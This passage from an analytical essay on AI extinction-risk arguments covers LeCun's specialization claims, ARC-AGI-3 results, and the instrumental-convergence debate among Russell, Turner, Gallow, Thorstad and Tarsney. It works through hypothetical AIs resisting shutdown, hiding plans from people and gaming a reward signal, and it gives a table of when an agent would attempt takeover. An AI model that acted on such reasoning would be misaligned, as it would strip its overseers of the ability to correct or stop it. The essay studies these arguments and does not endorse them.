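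His other example is better evidence that the brain is specialized. In it, a surgeon cuts a baby's optic nerve and inserts a device that shuffles the signals from its million fibers, always in the same way. All the information still reaches the brain, but LeCun expects that the child would never see as well as other people, because the visual cortex is already wired for a world in which nearby points are related. Its cells mostly connect to their neighbors, and the device would send signals from neighboring points to cells that are far apart.

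Engineers face the same choice when they design a network. One that connects every input to every unit in the next layer learns just as well from shuffled pictures as from normal ones. Convolutional networks, which LeCun pioneered, connect only nearby points. They usually need fewer examples to learn from normal pictures, but shuffling removes that advantage.

### No free lunch

Computer scientists call this kind of trade-off "no free lunch". In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known theorems of that name, which cover methods of searching for the best solution to a problem. In the version for learning, all methods do equally well on unseen cases when averaged over every possible problem, with each problem counted equally.

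With the three fibers, for example, suppose a learner sees the correct answers for 7 of the 8 patterns and has to guess the eighth. Of the 256 possible rules, two fit the 7 answers it has seen, and they give different answers for the eighth. If both rules are equally likely, the learner will be right half the time, however it chooses its guess. Any method that does better than chance on some rules must do worse than chance on others.

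LeCun told Manyika that because of these theorems "there can never be a completely general intelligence". That is correct if "completely general" means better than chance at everything. But the proof depends on giving every possible problem equal weight, and problems in the real world are not equally common. Objects persist from one moment to the next, and similar causes tend to have similar effects. A learner that expects such regularities does better than chance in nearly every situation people care about, and worse only where the regularities fail.

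LeCun's second mathematical point is about computing time. In the 1950s, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon built a program called the General Problem Solver, on the principle that a machine can solve any problem by searching through possible answers and checking them. As LeCun and Manyika discuss, the search usually takes too long to finish. There are about 6 × 10^16 possible round trips through 20 cities, and each added city multiplies that number. Yet software finds very good routes through thousands of cities without checking every route. The length of a complete search is a reason to expect imperfect answers from any machine, but an AI doesn't need perfect answers to compete with people, who can't check every possibility either.

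The mathematics proves that no learner is good at everything, but it doesn't rule out a learner that is good at everything that matters for power over people. Those skills are few, and include science, engineering, persuasion and military planning. Human brains have already learned all of them. If LeCun is right that human intelligence is narrow, then narrow intelligence was enough for humans to take over most of the planet.

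### LeCun's replacement for AGI

LeCun and three co-authors propose a different goal for the field in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that a useful definition must describe something feasible, be consistent, and give researchers a way to measure progress, and they reject each of the popular definitions of AGI on one of these grounds. They consider Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible because no system with finite resources can perform well in every computable environment. They consider Hassabis's definition, a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can do, inconsistent because a list of human tasks isn't general. OpenAI's definition covers most economically valuable work, which they say nobody can measure because the list of tasks keeps growing.

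They also answer Hassabis directly, arguing that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they doubt, its limited memory, time and attention let it handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They write that people feel general "because we can't perceive our blind spots, not because we lack them". This is a good answer to the claim that brains can learn anything, but it does not address Hassabis's observation that brains have learned an extraordinary range of things that evolution did not prepare them for.

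They recommend Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which they define as AI that can adapt "to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns a new skill. They expect specialized systems to perform best, because training on unrelated tasks can make a network worse at each of them. In their example, an AI that folds both proteins and laundry will probably be worse at folding proteins than one that specializes in proteins. They leave open who decides which tasks are useful.

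Replacing AGI with SAI does not reduce the risk. Hacking, persuasion and weapons design are tasks that humans can do, so an AI that fits the definition of SAI could learn to do all of them better than people. The first step of the argument for extinction risk requires no more ability than that. One of the paper's five positions is that AI need not be general to be "extremely useful", and it is hard to see why it would need to be general to be dangerous.

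Goldfeder and colleagues' preference for specialists may not matter to the risk, because it doesn't rule out combining these skills in one system. They accept that a single system can contain specialists, and they point out that some of today's large models already do something like this by sending different inputs to different parts of the network. They also suggest combining separate ones into larger systems, with engineers designing how the specialists coordinate. Whatever it was called, a set of specialists under one planner would have the combined skills of all its members.

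Goldfeder and colleagues attribute much of the public disagreement about AI to terminology rather than evidence. That may be true of arguments about when AGI will arrive, since two people can see the same machine and disagree about whether it counts as AGI. Terminology explains much less of the disagreement about extinction risk, because LeCun and Hassabis could agree on definitions and still disagree about whether people would stay in control of a machine that outperformed them.

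### Chollet's case against an explosion

François Chollet, who created the Keras machine learning library, drew a bolder conclusion from the claim that all intelligence is specialized. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), he argued against the idea that an AI could improve its own design, use its greater intelligence to improve it again, and soon far surpass human intelligence.

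Chollet argued that intelligence is always specific to a situation. A human brain is suited to a human body and to growing up among people, and it would be of little use in the body of an octopus. He also argued that surroundings limit what a clever mind can achieve, and his evidence was that most people with very high IQs do nothing remarkable. In his view, the abilities that seem to come from individual brains mostly come from civilization, which stores knowledge in books and tools. No single brain has ever designed an intelligence greater than its own, so he saw no reason to expect that of a single AI.

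He added that self-improving systems already exist. Science is one example, since it produces instruments and computers that help scientists do more science. Yet he estimated that it has progressed at a roughly steady pace while the number of scientists and their funding grew exponentially. He attributed this to early discoveries being easier and to researchers spending more time keeping up with one another as a field grows.

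Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest people to warn of extinction from AI, published a reply within days. He answered the appeal to no free lunch by pointing out that the real universe is orderly, so a mind can be good at a huge range of real problems without being good at all imaginable ones. Humans, for example, have brains that evolved for life on the savanna, yet they went on to build rockets. He also thought Chollet was comparing the wrong minds, because the difference between an average person and a genius is small next to the difference between a chimpanzee and a person. A chimpanzee brought up in a human home does not learn physics, because surroundings only help a brain that can make use of them.

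Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about generality. Neither man could settle whether an intelligence explosion would happen, because that depends on how fast the returns to self-improvement diminish. Suppose an AI's first round of self-improvement adds 10 points on some ability scale, and each later round adds r times the previous round's gain, where r is fixed. If r is below 1, the total gain can never exceed 10/(1 − r), which is 20 points if r is 0.5 and 100 points if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the total gain has no limit.

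Chollet's history of science is a reason to think that r is below 1. But it covers a period when scientists' tools improved and their brains stayed the same, so it may be a poor guide to what happens when the researchers themselves improve. A process that slows down could also level off well above human ability, so Chollet's argument is stronger against the fear of a sudden leap than against the fear of very capable AI.

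### The test that was supposed to be hard

Two years later, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet offered a definition of his own. He proposed that a system's intelligence is its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". Skill alone isn't enough, because a developer can buy skill with more training data or more built-in knowledge. The full formula averages over many tasks, but at its core is a ratio:

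intelligence ≈ difficulty of the new situations handled / (built-in knowledge + experience)

Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns. Under his definition, if two programs play chess equally well, one that learned from a thousand games is more intelligent than one that needed a billion. Goldfeder and colleagues call this the closest definition to their own, but they object to his use of the word "general" and to his wish to compare machines with people.

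Chollet built a test to match the definition. Each puzzle in the original version, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Each puzzle uses a new rule, so memorized answers should not help. He later co-founded ARC Prize, which maintains the tests and has made harder versions as AI systems caught up. ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. A player has to explore, guess the rules and the aim, then plan a way to win.

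People can solve every game in ARC-AGI-3. At launch, the best score by a leading AI model was Claude Opus 4.6's 0.5 percent, according to the April revision of ARC Prize's launch paper. ARC Prize's post on Claude Opus 5 reports that the model had reached 30.16 percent by July 24. On September 3, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent at a cost of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

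On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9 percent. The two results came from different harnesses, which are the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. According to ASCII's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*, the higher score came from a "Provider Adapter", which preserves OpenAI's record of the model's reasoning from one move to the next. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ARC Prize also revised five metrics after the launch.

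62.7 percent is the fairer number for comparing Astra with other companies' models, since the Standard harness is the condition they share. But Constantin's title overstates the harness's role, because a program that preserves a model's reasoning doesn't add any of its own. Even the lower figure is more than a hundred times the best score in March.

How Astra played also bears on LeCun's view that language models have no model of the world. ARC Prize posted that Astra builds the most precise symbolic model of unfamiliar environments that ARC Prize has seen. In one game, Astra kept compact notes on which way a hub was pointing, how long each mechanism was, and what each control did. Marcus (2026) quotes these posts in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* and feels vindicated, having argued for years that AI needs symbolic world models. He accepts that Astra looks like a genuine advance, but doubts that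 the ability will carry over to open-ended real-world tasks and calls its robustness the key unknown.

ASCII reports that Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of the levels, and about half as many on average. Counting actions within the game comes close to what Chollet wanted to measure, but it leaves out a large part. His formula also lowers a system's score for everything it learned beforehand, and Astra's training included vastly more text than any person could read.

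In his best-known judgment on language models, from 2024, Chollet said that they were a dead end for AGI and that OpenAI had set progress back by five to ten years. Afifi-Sabet, in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, presents this as his steadfast belief. The article also says that no language model has come close to succeeding on Chollet's ARC benchmark, but that is no longer true. In December 2024, after OpenAI's o3 had done well on the first version of the benchmark, Chollet proposed a practical criterion, writing that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

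ARC Prize takes a similar position on Astra. According to ASCII, it describes ARC-AGI-3 as a limited test in closed environments and denies that a near-perfect score proves AGI. That caution is reasonable, especially since the test lasted only six months. Still, skeptics can no longer cite ARC-AGI-3 as proof that these systems only replay what they have memorized.

### Would a clever machine misunderstand?

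Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has a different doubt about superintelligence. She thinks it cannot exist without common sense, or without the feelings and values that shape human thought. In a 2019 New York Times essay, she discussed an example from Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley. People ask a superintelligent machine to return the carbon dioxide in the air to its preindustrial level, and it decides that the best method is to get rid of the people. Mitchell found it inconsistent that the machine in such stories understands the world well enough to defeat all of humanity but lacks the common sense to see that nobody wanted this.

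Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who brought the topic to a wide audience, had already replied to this kind of objection in *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote that a machine may fully understand what its makers meant, but its goal is whatever they actually gave it. Understanding what someone wants doesn't by itself motivate an agent to do it. A swindler can understand what his customers want and still cheat them. Similarly, people who know that sex evolved because it led to children still use contraception.

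In the planner that LeCun wants to build, for example, all of the understanding is in the world model, and a separate score ranks the predicted outcomes. As the model improves, it will predict more accurately that people would be horrified by a plan. Unless their horror lowers the plan's rank, that prediction won't by itself count against the plan, and it may lead the planner to hide the plan from them.

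Mitchell's objection has force against the older stories, in which a machine destroys the world because it takes an instruction too literally. Language models usually interpret requests sensibly, so a developer can train one to do what people mean instead of writing out every exception. It is uncertain whether this training produces a system that has the goal of doing what people mean, or one that has only learned what gets a good rating. The two could behave identically until deceiving people was more advantageous.

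Her stronger claim, that great intelligence must bring humanlike values with it, would be much more reassuring if true. But the evidence for it comes from human minds, in which intelligence and feeling developed together, and LeCun says AI will differ from humans in exactly this respect. His argument that AI will be safe because it lacks human drives and her argument that it will be safe because it must have human values cannot both be right.

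### How much generality does the risk need?

Some researchers who worry about extinction do treat generality as essential. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes AGI as a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable humans. It attributes people's effectiveness to this combination and contrasts AGI with today's systems, which may be highly capable but narrow, or general but in need of constant supervision. A chess program, for example, has superhuman intelligence within its one domain but is not dangerous.

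But a system can be far more general than a chess program without being able to do everything. Astra shows how uneven a powerful system can be. ASCII reports that it scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, and 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which covers software development and similar work. OpenAI classed its cyber capabilities as "Critical", the top level in the company's safety rules. Restricting what Astra may do for its users did not require settling whether it was generally intelligent.

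In a November 2026 post reported by NDTV, LeCun complained that AI still cannot drive everywhere by itself and called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". NDTV also quotes Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, who said that some models are already superhuman in particular fields but struggle with things that people find easy. He also said that superintelligence could be just a year to 18 months away. The two men disagree about how to describe the same uneven abilities, but settling that would not show which skills AI must lack for people to be safe.

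How broad an AI's abilities must be depends on the route to disaster. If a person uses it to design a pathogen, the AI needs skill in biology, and the person can supply the rest. An AI that tried to take control by itself would need much broader abilities, because it would have to gain access to money and equipment, deceive or persuade people, and respond when they did something unexpected. A gap in any of these abilities might stop it. Its opponents would also look for its weak points, and a system trained on a narrow range of situations would have many.

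This is the strongest version of the objection. It suggests that a takeover is harder than test scores imply, whether or not general intelligence exists. But an AI could get around many gaps in its abilities. A system that can't drive a truck could pay someone to do it. One that was very good at machine learning research could build or train another system with the abilities it lacked, which makes research a more worrying skill than most.

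An AI that learns quickly would also have fewer lasting gaps in its abilities. Goldfeder and colleagues want to measure progress by speed of learning. If the field adopts and reaches their goal, a list of what a system cannot do will be accurate only until the system has a reason to learn those things.

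## Does intelligence bring a drive to dominate?

In a 2019 Scientific American article, LeCun and Zador argue that even an AI with all the skills needed to overpower people would have no reason to do so. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. Under this definition, intelligence helps an AI achieve a goal but does not determine what the goal is. They compare it to horns, which an animal can use to fight for rank but which do not make it want rank.

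They argue that the drives to survive and to dominate come from natural selection, which AI never went through. People choose an AI's goals, so it will have these drives only if someone builds them in. In their view, people came to assume that intelligence always brings a wish to dominate because the two went together in our ancestors, for whom rank helped with reproduction.

The last step of the argument was easier to defend in 2019 than it is now. A language model learns from a vast amount of human writing, and *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) notes that these texts express very diverse human goals and values. Some of the people in them want power. A model that learns to imitate people could pick up something like their ambition, or just as well their modesty, without natural selection and without anyone intending it. Developers can therefore no longer be sure that a drive is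 absent just because they did not put it there.

### Elephants, orangutans and clever people

The elephant is the essay's best example. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Males and females of one species are presumably about equally intelligent, so intelligence can't explain the difference. LeCun and Zador suggest that dominance correlates with testosterone instead. They cite no measurements for this, but their main claim doesn't depend on it, because a single intelligent animal that doesn't seek rank shows that intelligence can exist without the drive.

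Orangutans are weaker evidence for the same point. Females do not seek dominance, but males sometimes fight over them. Orangutans also live mostly alone, so one that ruled its neighbors would gain very little. Their behavior is therefore a poor guide to what an intelligent agent would do if power helped it a great deal.

How people treat orangutans is a better guide. People are more capable than orangutans and have no particular drive to dominate them, but they still destroy orangutans' homes when they clear forests for timber or farmland. Worried researchers fear that AI could harm people in much the same way.

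LeCun and Zador's last example is that even among people, those who seek positions of power are "rarely the smartest among us". They offer no evidence for this, and it would prove little even if it were true, because it concerns people who want power as a career. A brilliant mathematician who would hate to run a department still wants a salary and a secure job, because she needs them to do mathematics.

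### Fetching the coffee

In September 2019 LeCun posted the essay on Facebook, and several well-known researchers argued about it in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread. A commenter named Elliot Olds started the discussion by saying that LeCun had never addressed the main worry. Olds wrote that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market will resist being shut down, because it can't make money while it is off.

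Stuart Russell illustrated the same idea with a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off before it gets the coffee, but the robot can press a button that switches off the person. However small the chance of a shutdown, the robot's best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button. Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation", and it doesn't require the robot to have hatred or a survival instinct.

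LeCun answered that he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people smart enough to build superintelligent machines were foolish enough to give them objectives without safeguards. He added that such machines would have physical weaknesses and that people could build other machines to stop them. He also disputed the motive itself, arguing that once the robot has brought the coffee, its drive to preserve itself disappears and its owner can turn it off. He claimed that sub-goals are "much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives", since otherwise orangutans would try to dominate one another.

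A small calculation helps with both replies. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, and there is a 5 percent chance that someone switches it off on the way. Preventing the shutdown costs c, in time, effort or risk. If the robot leaves the switch alone, it can expect 0.95. If it blocks the switch, it gets 1 − c. It therefore blocks the switch whenever

1 − c > 0.95, that is, whenever c < 0.05

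Russell's version leaves out what the robot would lose by preventing a shutdown, so even the smallest chance of a shutdown gives the robot a reason to prevent it. In general, preventing a shutdown is worth q × V to the robot, where q is the chance of a shutdown and V is the value of the remaining task.

LeCun is right that the robot's motive to stay on ends with the task, because V is zero once it delivers the coffee. But the robot could do its damage before then, and many valuable jobs have no natural end. If the robot serves one coffee a day for a year, a permanent shutdown on the first morning would lose all 365 coffees. A 5 percent risk of shutdown that morning makes blocking the switch worth 18.25 coffees. People will want AI agents to guard networks or run companies, and those jobs are more like serving coffee every day for a year than delivering one cup.

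The calculation also shows that a sub-goal's strength depends on how much the main goal would lose without it. For a single coffee, staying on is worth only 0.05, so a small inconvenience would outweigh it. But sub-goals can also be very strong. Most people want money for what it buys, and they spend much of their lives earning it. Orangutans may not seek power because they have little use for it or because they don't plan far enough ahead to see its use. Neither explanation would apply to the planner that LeCun wants to build if power helped it achieve its goals.

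Zador objected that a robot that isn't all-powerful would take a serious risk by attacking people, because they may retaliate, so c would be large. An all-powerful robot, he said, could protect itself in countless other ways, such as by putting an impenetrable force field around the off switch. He concluded that killing everyone would almost never be the best plan. Russell replied that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

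Zador's argument is a reason to think extinction is less likely, since an agent can protect itself without killing anyone. It is a much weaker reason to think existential catastrophe is less likely, because people who could never switch off a powerful AI might have permanently lost control of their future.

### Can a penalty cover every case?

LeCun and Zador's natural answer to the coffee robot is to add a penalty to its objective. If interfering with the switch costs the robot p points, it interferes only when

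c + p < 0.05

So any penalty above 0.05 stops it, even when interference has no other downside. LeCun compared such safeguards to the brakes on a car and asked why anyone would be stupid enough to leave them out.

Russell doubted that designers could anticipate every case, though he did not deny that penalties work in one like this. What the penalty covers is a bigger problem than its size, although a penalty of 0.1 set for single cups is far too low for a year of them. If it applies only to disabling the person, the robot can hide the switch or start a copy of itself elsewhere. A penalty on every act that makes a shutdown less likely would cover those acts, but it might also punish a robot for doing its job so well that nobody wants to turn it off.

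Penalties also deter less when training applies them inconsistently. If training penalizes interference only when people notice it, and they notice one time in ten, a penalty of p deters as much as a penalty of p/10 applied every time, so p has to exceed 0.5 to stop the coffee robot. The system also has to recognize the behavior correctly. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) recounts an experiment in which an agent had to minimize the number of visibly dry tomato plants. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them.

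LeCun pointed out that societies have dealt with bad incentives for thousands of years, using laws that add penalties to people's objectives. He argued that machines should be easier to control than people because engineers can change a machine's objectives directly. He also claimed that threats to humanity's existence have to be "explicitly designed as such", and Russell answered with the example of fossil-fuel companies. A company has no testosterone or instinct for rank, yet these companies, he wrote, foresaw global warming decades ago and campaigned successfully to keep selling fuel. The example shows that an organization can do great harm in pursuit of an ordinary goal. It is less clear whether the companies acted without human drives, since the people who run them have ambitions of their own.

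Russell proposed that we stop giving machines a fixed objective. A machine that is uncertain what people want should leave alone anything whose value it doesn't know. This could help with the off switch. Suppose the robot believes that its owner will reach for the switch only when the coffee would do harm, for example because he has just found out that the milk is off. Good coffee is worth 1, harmful coffee is worth −10, and the chance of harm is 5%. Blocking the switch then has an expected value of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−10) = 0.45. Leaving it alone has an expected value of 0.95, because the owner will stop only the harmful coffee. The robot therefore accepts the shutdown without any penalty for resisting, as long as it trusts its owner's reasons.

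By the end of the thread, LeCun and Russell agreed that designing good objectives is hard. Bengio suggested that the remaining disagreement might be about how much risk to tolerate: LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance that people could fix badly chosen objectives, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk to humanity. Neither side had given any reason to think the chance was 99.9 percent rather than 90. Still, Bengio's summary shows that the argument had moved from what goals a machine would have to how well people could correct it. In their essay, LeCun and Zador discuss elephants and primates but say little about correction.

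### The thesis behind the coffee robot

The coffee robot is an example of instrumental convergence, an idea that the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro described in 2008 in "The Basic AI Drives". The title has probably added to the confusion, because his "drives" are steps that a rational agent would take toward some other goal, not wants in LeCun and Zador's sense. Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard form in 2012. He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because attaining them would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. His list includes survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

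Keeping one's goals is the least obvious item on the list. An agent that wants to make paperclips can predict that it will make fewer if someone changes its goal, so by default it has a reason to prevent the change. There are exceptions, such as an agent that might want to change its own goals so that it always honored contracts, because others would then trust it (*AGI Safety Literature Review*, 2018).

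Bostrom combined instrumental convergence with what he calls the orthogonality thesis, that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. LeCun and Zador rely on a very similar premise when they write that intelligence does not supply the goal. They agree with Bostrom that intelligence by itself won't make a machine want to rule, but by the same reasoning, it won't make a machine care about people either.

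### What Turner and his colleagues proved

Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally that intelligent agents would tend to seek power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They cite LeCun and Zador's essay for the opposing view that such fears come from treating AI as if it were human.

They work with Markov decision processes, the kind of toy world that Russell used for his robot. The world has a finite number of states, each with a reward, and in each state the agent chooses an action that leads to another state. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, and an optimal policy is one that yields the highest possible total discounted reward.

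Suppose an agent can end up in any one of three states and then stay there forever: switched off, in room A or in room B. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these states in six ways. Being switched off gets the highest reward in two of them, and the agent does best to stay on in the other four. With 100 final states, being switched off would be best in only 1 percent of the rankings. Staying on is usually best, even though nothing in the example gives the agent a wish to survive, because it leads to more of the final states and the one with the highest reward is more likely to be among them.

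Turner and colleagues prove a general version, which starts with any assignment of rewards to states and covers every way of shuffling those rewards among the states. If one action leads to a part of the world that offers a copy of every option available after a second action, and perhaps more, then at least as many shufflings favor the first action as favor the second. This holds under certain conditions on how the two parts connect. A related theorem implies that, for agents that care about their long-run average reward, most shufflings make it best to avoid a permanent shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favor staying alive, although most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

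They also define power as the average success that an agent could achieve across many possible goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of (best achievable total from s − reward in s)

Subtracting the reward in s excludes what the agent receives just for being in its current state, and the fraction keeps the result finite when the agent gives a lot of weight to distant rewards. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can choose between two places to stay has a power of 2/3, the average value of the higher of two such numbers.

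If the agent can immediately reach any of n such places, its power is n/(n + 1). Going from 1 option to 10 raises power from 0.5 to about 0.91, but going from 100 to 1,000 adds less than 0.01. So if goals were like these random rewards, an agent that already had plenty of options would gain almost nothing from taking over the world, and a tiny penalty would be enough to stop it. But the gains need not level off for an agent that wants as much of something as possible.

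The proofs concern optimal behavior, but trained systems rarely behave optimally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this is true even of superhuman policies and that their results cover only finite worlds, but they expect the main conclusions to carry over. They only conjecture that agents would gather resources at the expense of others, and say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power, in their sense, would take power from others.

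LeCun had raised a related doubt in the Facebook thread. He wrote that AI systems at the time were trained in advance to optimize an objective and then carried out what they had learned "with no regards to the objective", so they couldn't invent new ways to achieve it. Language models still work largely this way. After training, they don't search for whatever would earn them the most reward, so the theorems apply to them only if training has produced behavior that resembles such a search.

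Turner later made a similar point about how people should use his results. In his *review of debate on instrumental convergence*, he wrote that "confusion hangs thick in the air" throughout the thread. He thought the participants should have specified an environment and their beliefs about the agent's objective, then debated how likely it was that seeking power would be optimal, or that the agent would learn to seek it. A chapter of his 2022 thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones.

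### Useful to have, worth pursuing

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects to a different part of the thesis. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he notes that Bostrom moves from a claim about what would be useful to an agent, such as technology and resources, to a claim about what the agent is likely to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many of his aims, but he isn't trying to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Whether something is worth pursuing depends on what the agent would have to give up, the chance of failure and the alternatives. A robot that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and develop new technology first.

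Some people reply that gaining power will have few drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so this reply depends on knowing the agent's desires, which Bostrom says nobody knows.

To see how much of the thesis is true, he imagines a superintelligence called Sia and picks her desires at random, with no bias toward any outcome. In a single decision between two acts, she is then exactly as likely to prefer either one. With three or more acts, she leans toward those that leave less to chance. The spread of possible values for an act is proportional to

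√(sum of the squared probabilities of its outcomes)

This figure is 1 for an act whose result is certain, about 0.71 for a coin toss between two results, and 0.1 for an act with 100 equally likely results. An act with a higher figure is more likely to be the best on the list, and also more likely to be the worst. Trying to take over the world would usually leave a lot to chance, which lowers its figure and makes it less likely to be the best act.

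Gallow finds two further tendencies when Sia faces a series of decisions. She leans toward keeping her present desires, as Bostrom predicted, and toward acts that give her more choices later. He does not find a general tendency toward survival, resources or power. Having more choices later can coincide with having more power, but not always. In a world without people, for instance, she would not have the choice of trading with them. He concludes that these tendencies give at best weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

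Even the claim that agents would tend to keep their goals is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Southan, Ward and Semler, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Sharadin raises a more basic problem in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means for an act to "promote" a goal, and Sharadin argues that neither of the two leading kinds of account is adequate.

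One of Gallow's results is less reassuring than his conclusion. He proves that an agent with random desires, facing a single decision among n acts, has at least a 1/2^(n − 1) chance of choosing any given act. With three acts, that is at least 25 percent, which would be alarming if one of them would disempower humanity, whether or not anyone called that outcome the default. With ten acts the bound falls to about 0.2 percent, though the actual chance could be higher. The reassurance therefore has to come from the fact that developers do not pick an AI's goals at random.

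Gallow mentions that doubt and sets it aside, but David Thorstad makes it central. He separates three claims: that power would help many agents, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The argument for existential catastrophe depends on the last claim, but most of the evidence supports only the first. Money would help Thorstad, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people.

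He thinks we can't infer much about the goals an agent will actually have from the proofs by Turner and colleagues, which count possible reward functions. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If those values were swapped, he would rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more ways to shuffle the values so that he would commit a crime, but it makes him no more likely to commit one, because his upbringing did not assign his values at random.

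In one example, he replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. In a toy world with rooms A and B and 98 dream states, 98 percent of the possible rankings would put a dream state first. By the theorem's logic, most agents should therefore choose to enter Dreamland, which would be an easy fix for the danger. But if any sensible agent would see all 98 dream states as much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent would choose.

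This weakens the theorem as a forecast. It doesn't affect Russell's coffee robot argument, because Russell specified a robot that wants only coffee and would accept nothing else in its place, so he didn't have to count other possible goals.

Thorstad accepts that trained goals will often be somewhat wrong, but he doubts they will be wrong enough to threaten human extinction. The usual examples involve very simple systems, such as an agent that was trained to open chests with keys and ended up hoarding keys. A language model, by contrast, understands what people mean. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

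That conversation is good evidence that the model understood the moral problem, but weaker evidence of what an agent would do during a long task in which it had something to gain. Only tests of its behavior can show that. Still, Thorstad's argument means that anyone who predicts catastrophic goals now has to explain why training that gives a system a detailed understanding of human values would leave it almost indifferent to them.

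*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* also criticizes the usual scenarios for treating an intelligent agent as an optimizer with one overriding goal. Language models choose their words partly at random from plausible continuations, guided by the conversation so far, and have absorbed many values. This describes a chatbot better than an agent trained with rewards for completing tasks, but it is a reason to expect AI systems to be less single-minded than the coffee robot.

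### When power is worth taking

Tarsney (2025) gives the most careful defense of instrumental convergence in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, a reply to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. He concedes that they have shown, a bit surprisingly, that nobody yet had a satisfactory general proof that power is a convergent goal, and he tries to supply one. He drops the assumption that agents add up rewards over time and allows them any ranking of final outcomes. He still assumes that agents maximize expected utility, meaning the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

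Tarsney concludes that the claim about power contains "at least an element of truth", but he also proves a limit on it. Often nobody can say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants, and in those cases the claim can't be used to make predictions. For example, control of a bank and control of a laboratory are both forms of power, and which is greater depends on the agent's goal.

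The difficulty shrinks as the power an agent could gain approaches total control. An agent that could bring about any outcome could bring about the one it most prefers, whatever that is. Tarsney therefore finds that the thesis predicts behavior better for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. This weakens any reassurance drawn from how today's systems behave, because the agents for which the thesis is most reliable don't exist yet.

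A rough calculation shows how this fits with the objections about the downsides of seizing control. Suppose an agent expects to achieve 90 percent of its goal by cooperating with people, all of it by seizing control, and none of it if it tries to seize control and fails. It should then try only if its chance of success is above 90 percent. If people would mostly block its goal, so that cooperating would achieve only 10 percent of it, the agent should try whenever its chance of success is above 10 percent.

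| What cooperation yields | Agent's concern for people | Chance of success needed to attempt a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of its goal | None | Above 90% |
| 50% of its goal | None | Above 50% |
| 10% of its goal | None | Above 10% |
| 10% of its goal | Counts the harm of an attempt as 0.5 | Above 60% |
| 10% of its goal | Counts the harm of an attempt as 0.9 | Never worth attempting |

The threat of retaliation, which Zador raises, keeps the chance of success low, and should do so for as long as people are stronger than the machine. The last two rows reflect Thorstad's point about caring for other things. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne illustrate this point with nation-states, which seek power without destroying every rival, perhaps because they give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. The three authors are sympathetic to the idea that AI systems might want power, but not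 strongly enough to seek human extinction.

LeCun and Zador's argument would not change any numbers in the table, because none of its agents has a drive to dominate. They give good reasons to think that AI won't want power for its own sake, which should reassure anyone whose fears come from *The Terminator*, but Russell never claimed that AI would want power for its own sake. Any of three things can deter an agent in the table: a poor chance of success, a goal that cooperation mostly satisfies, or enough concern for people. The first will weaken as AI becomes more capable, and the other two depend on what training produces.

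## Do AI models seek power or resist shutdown in tests?

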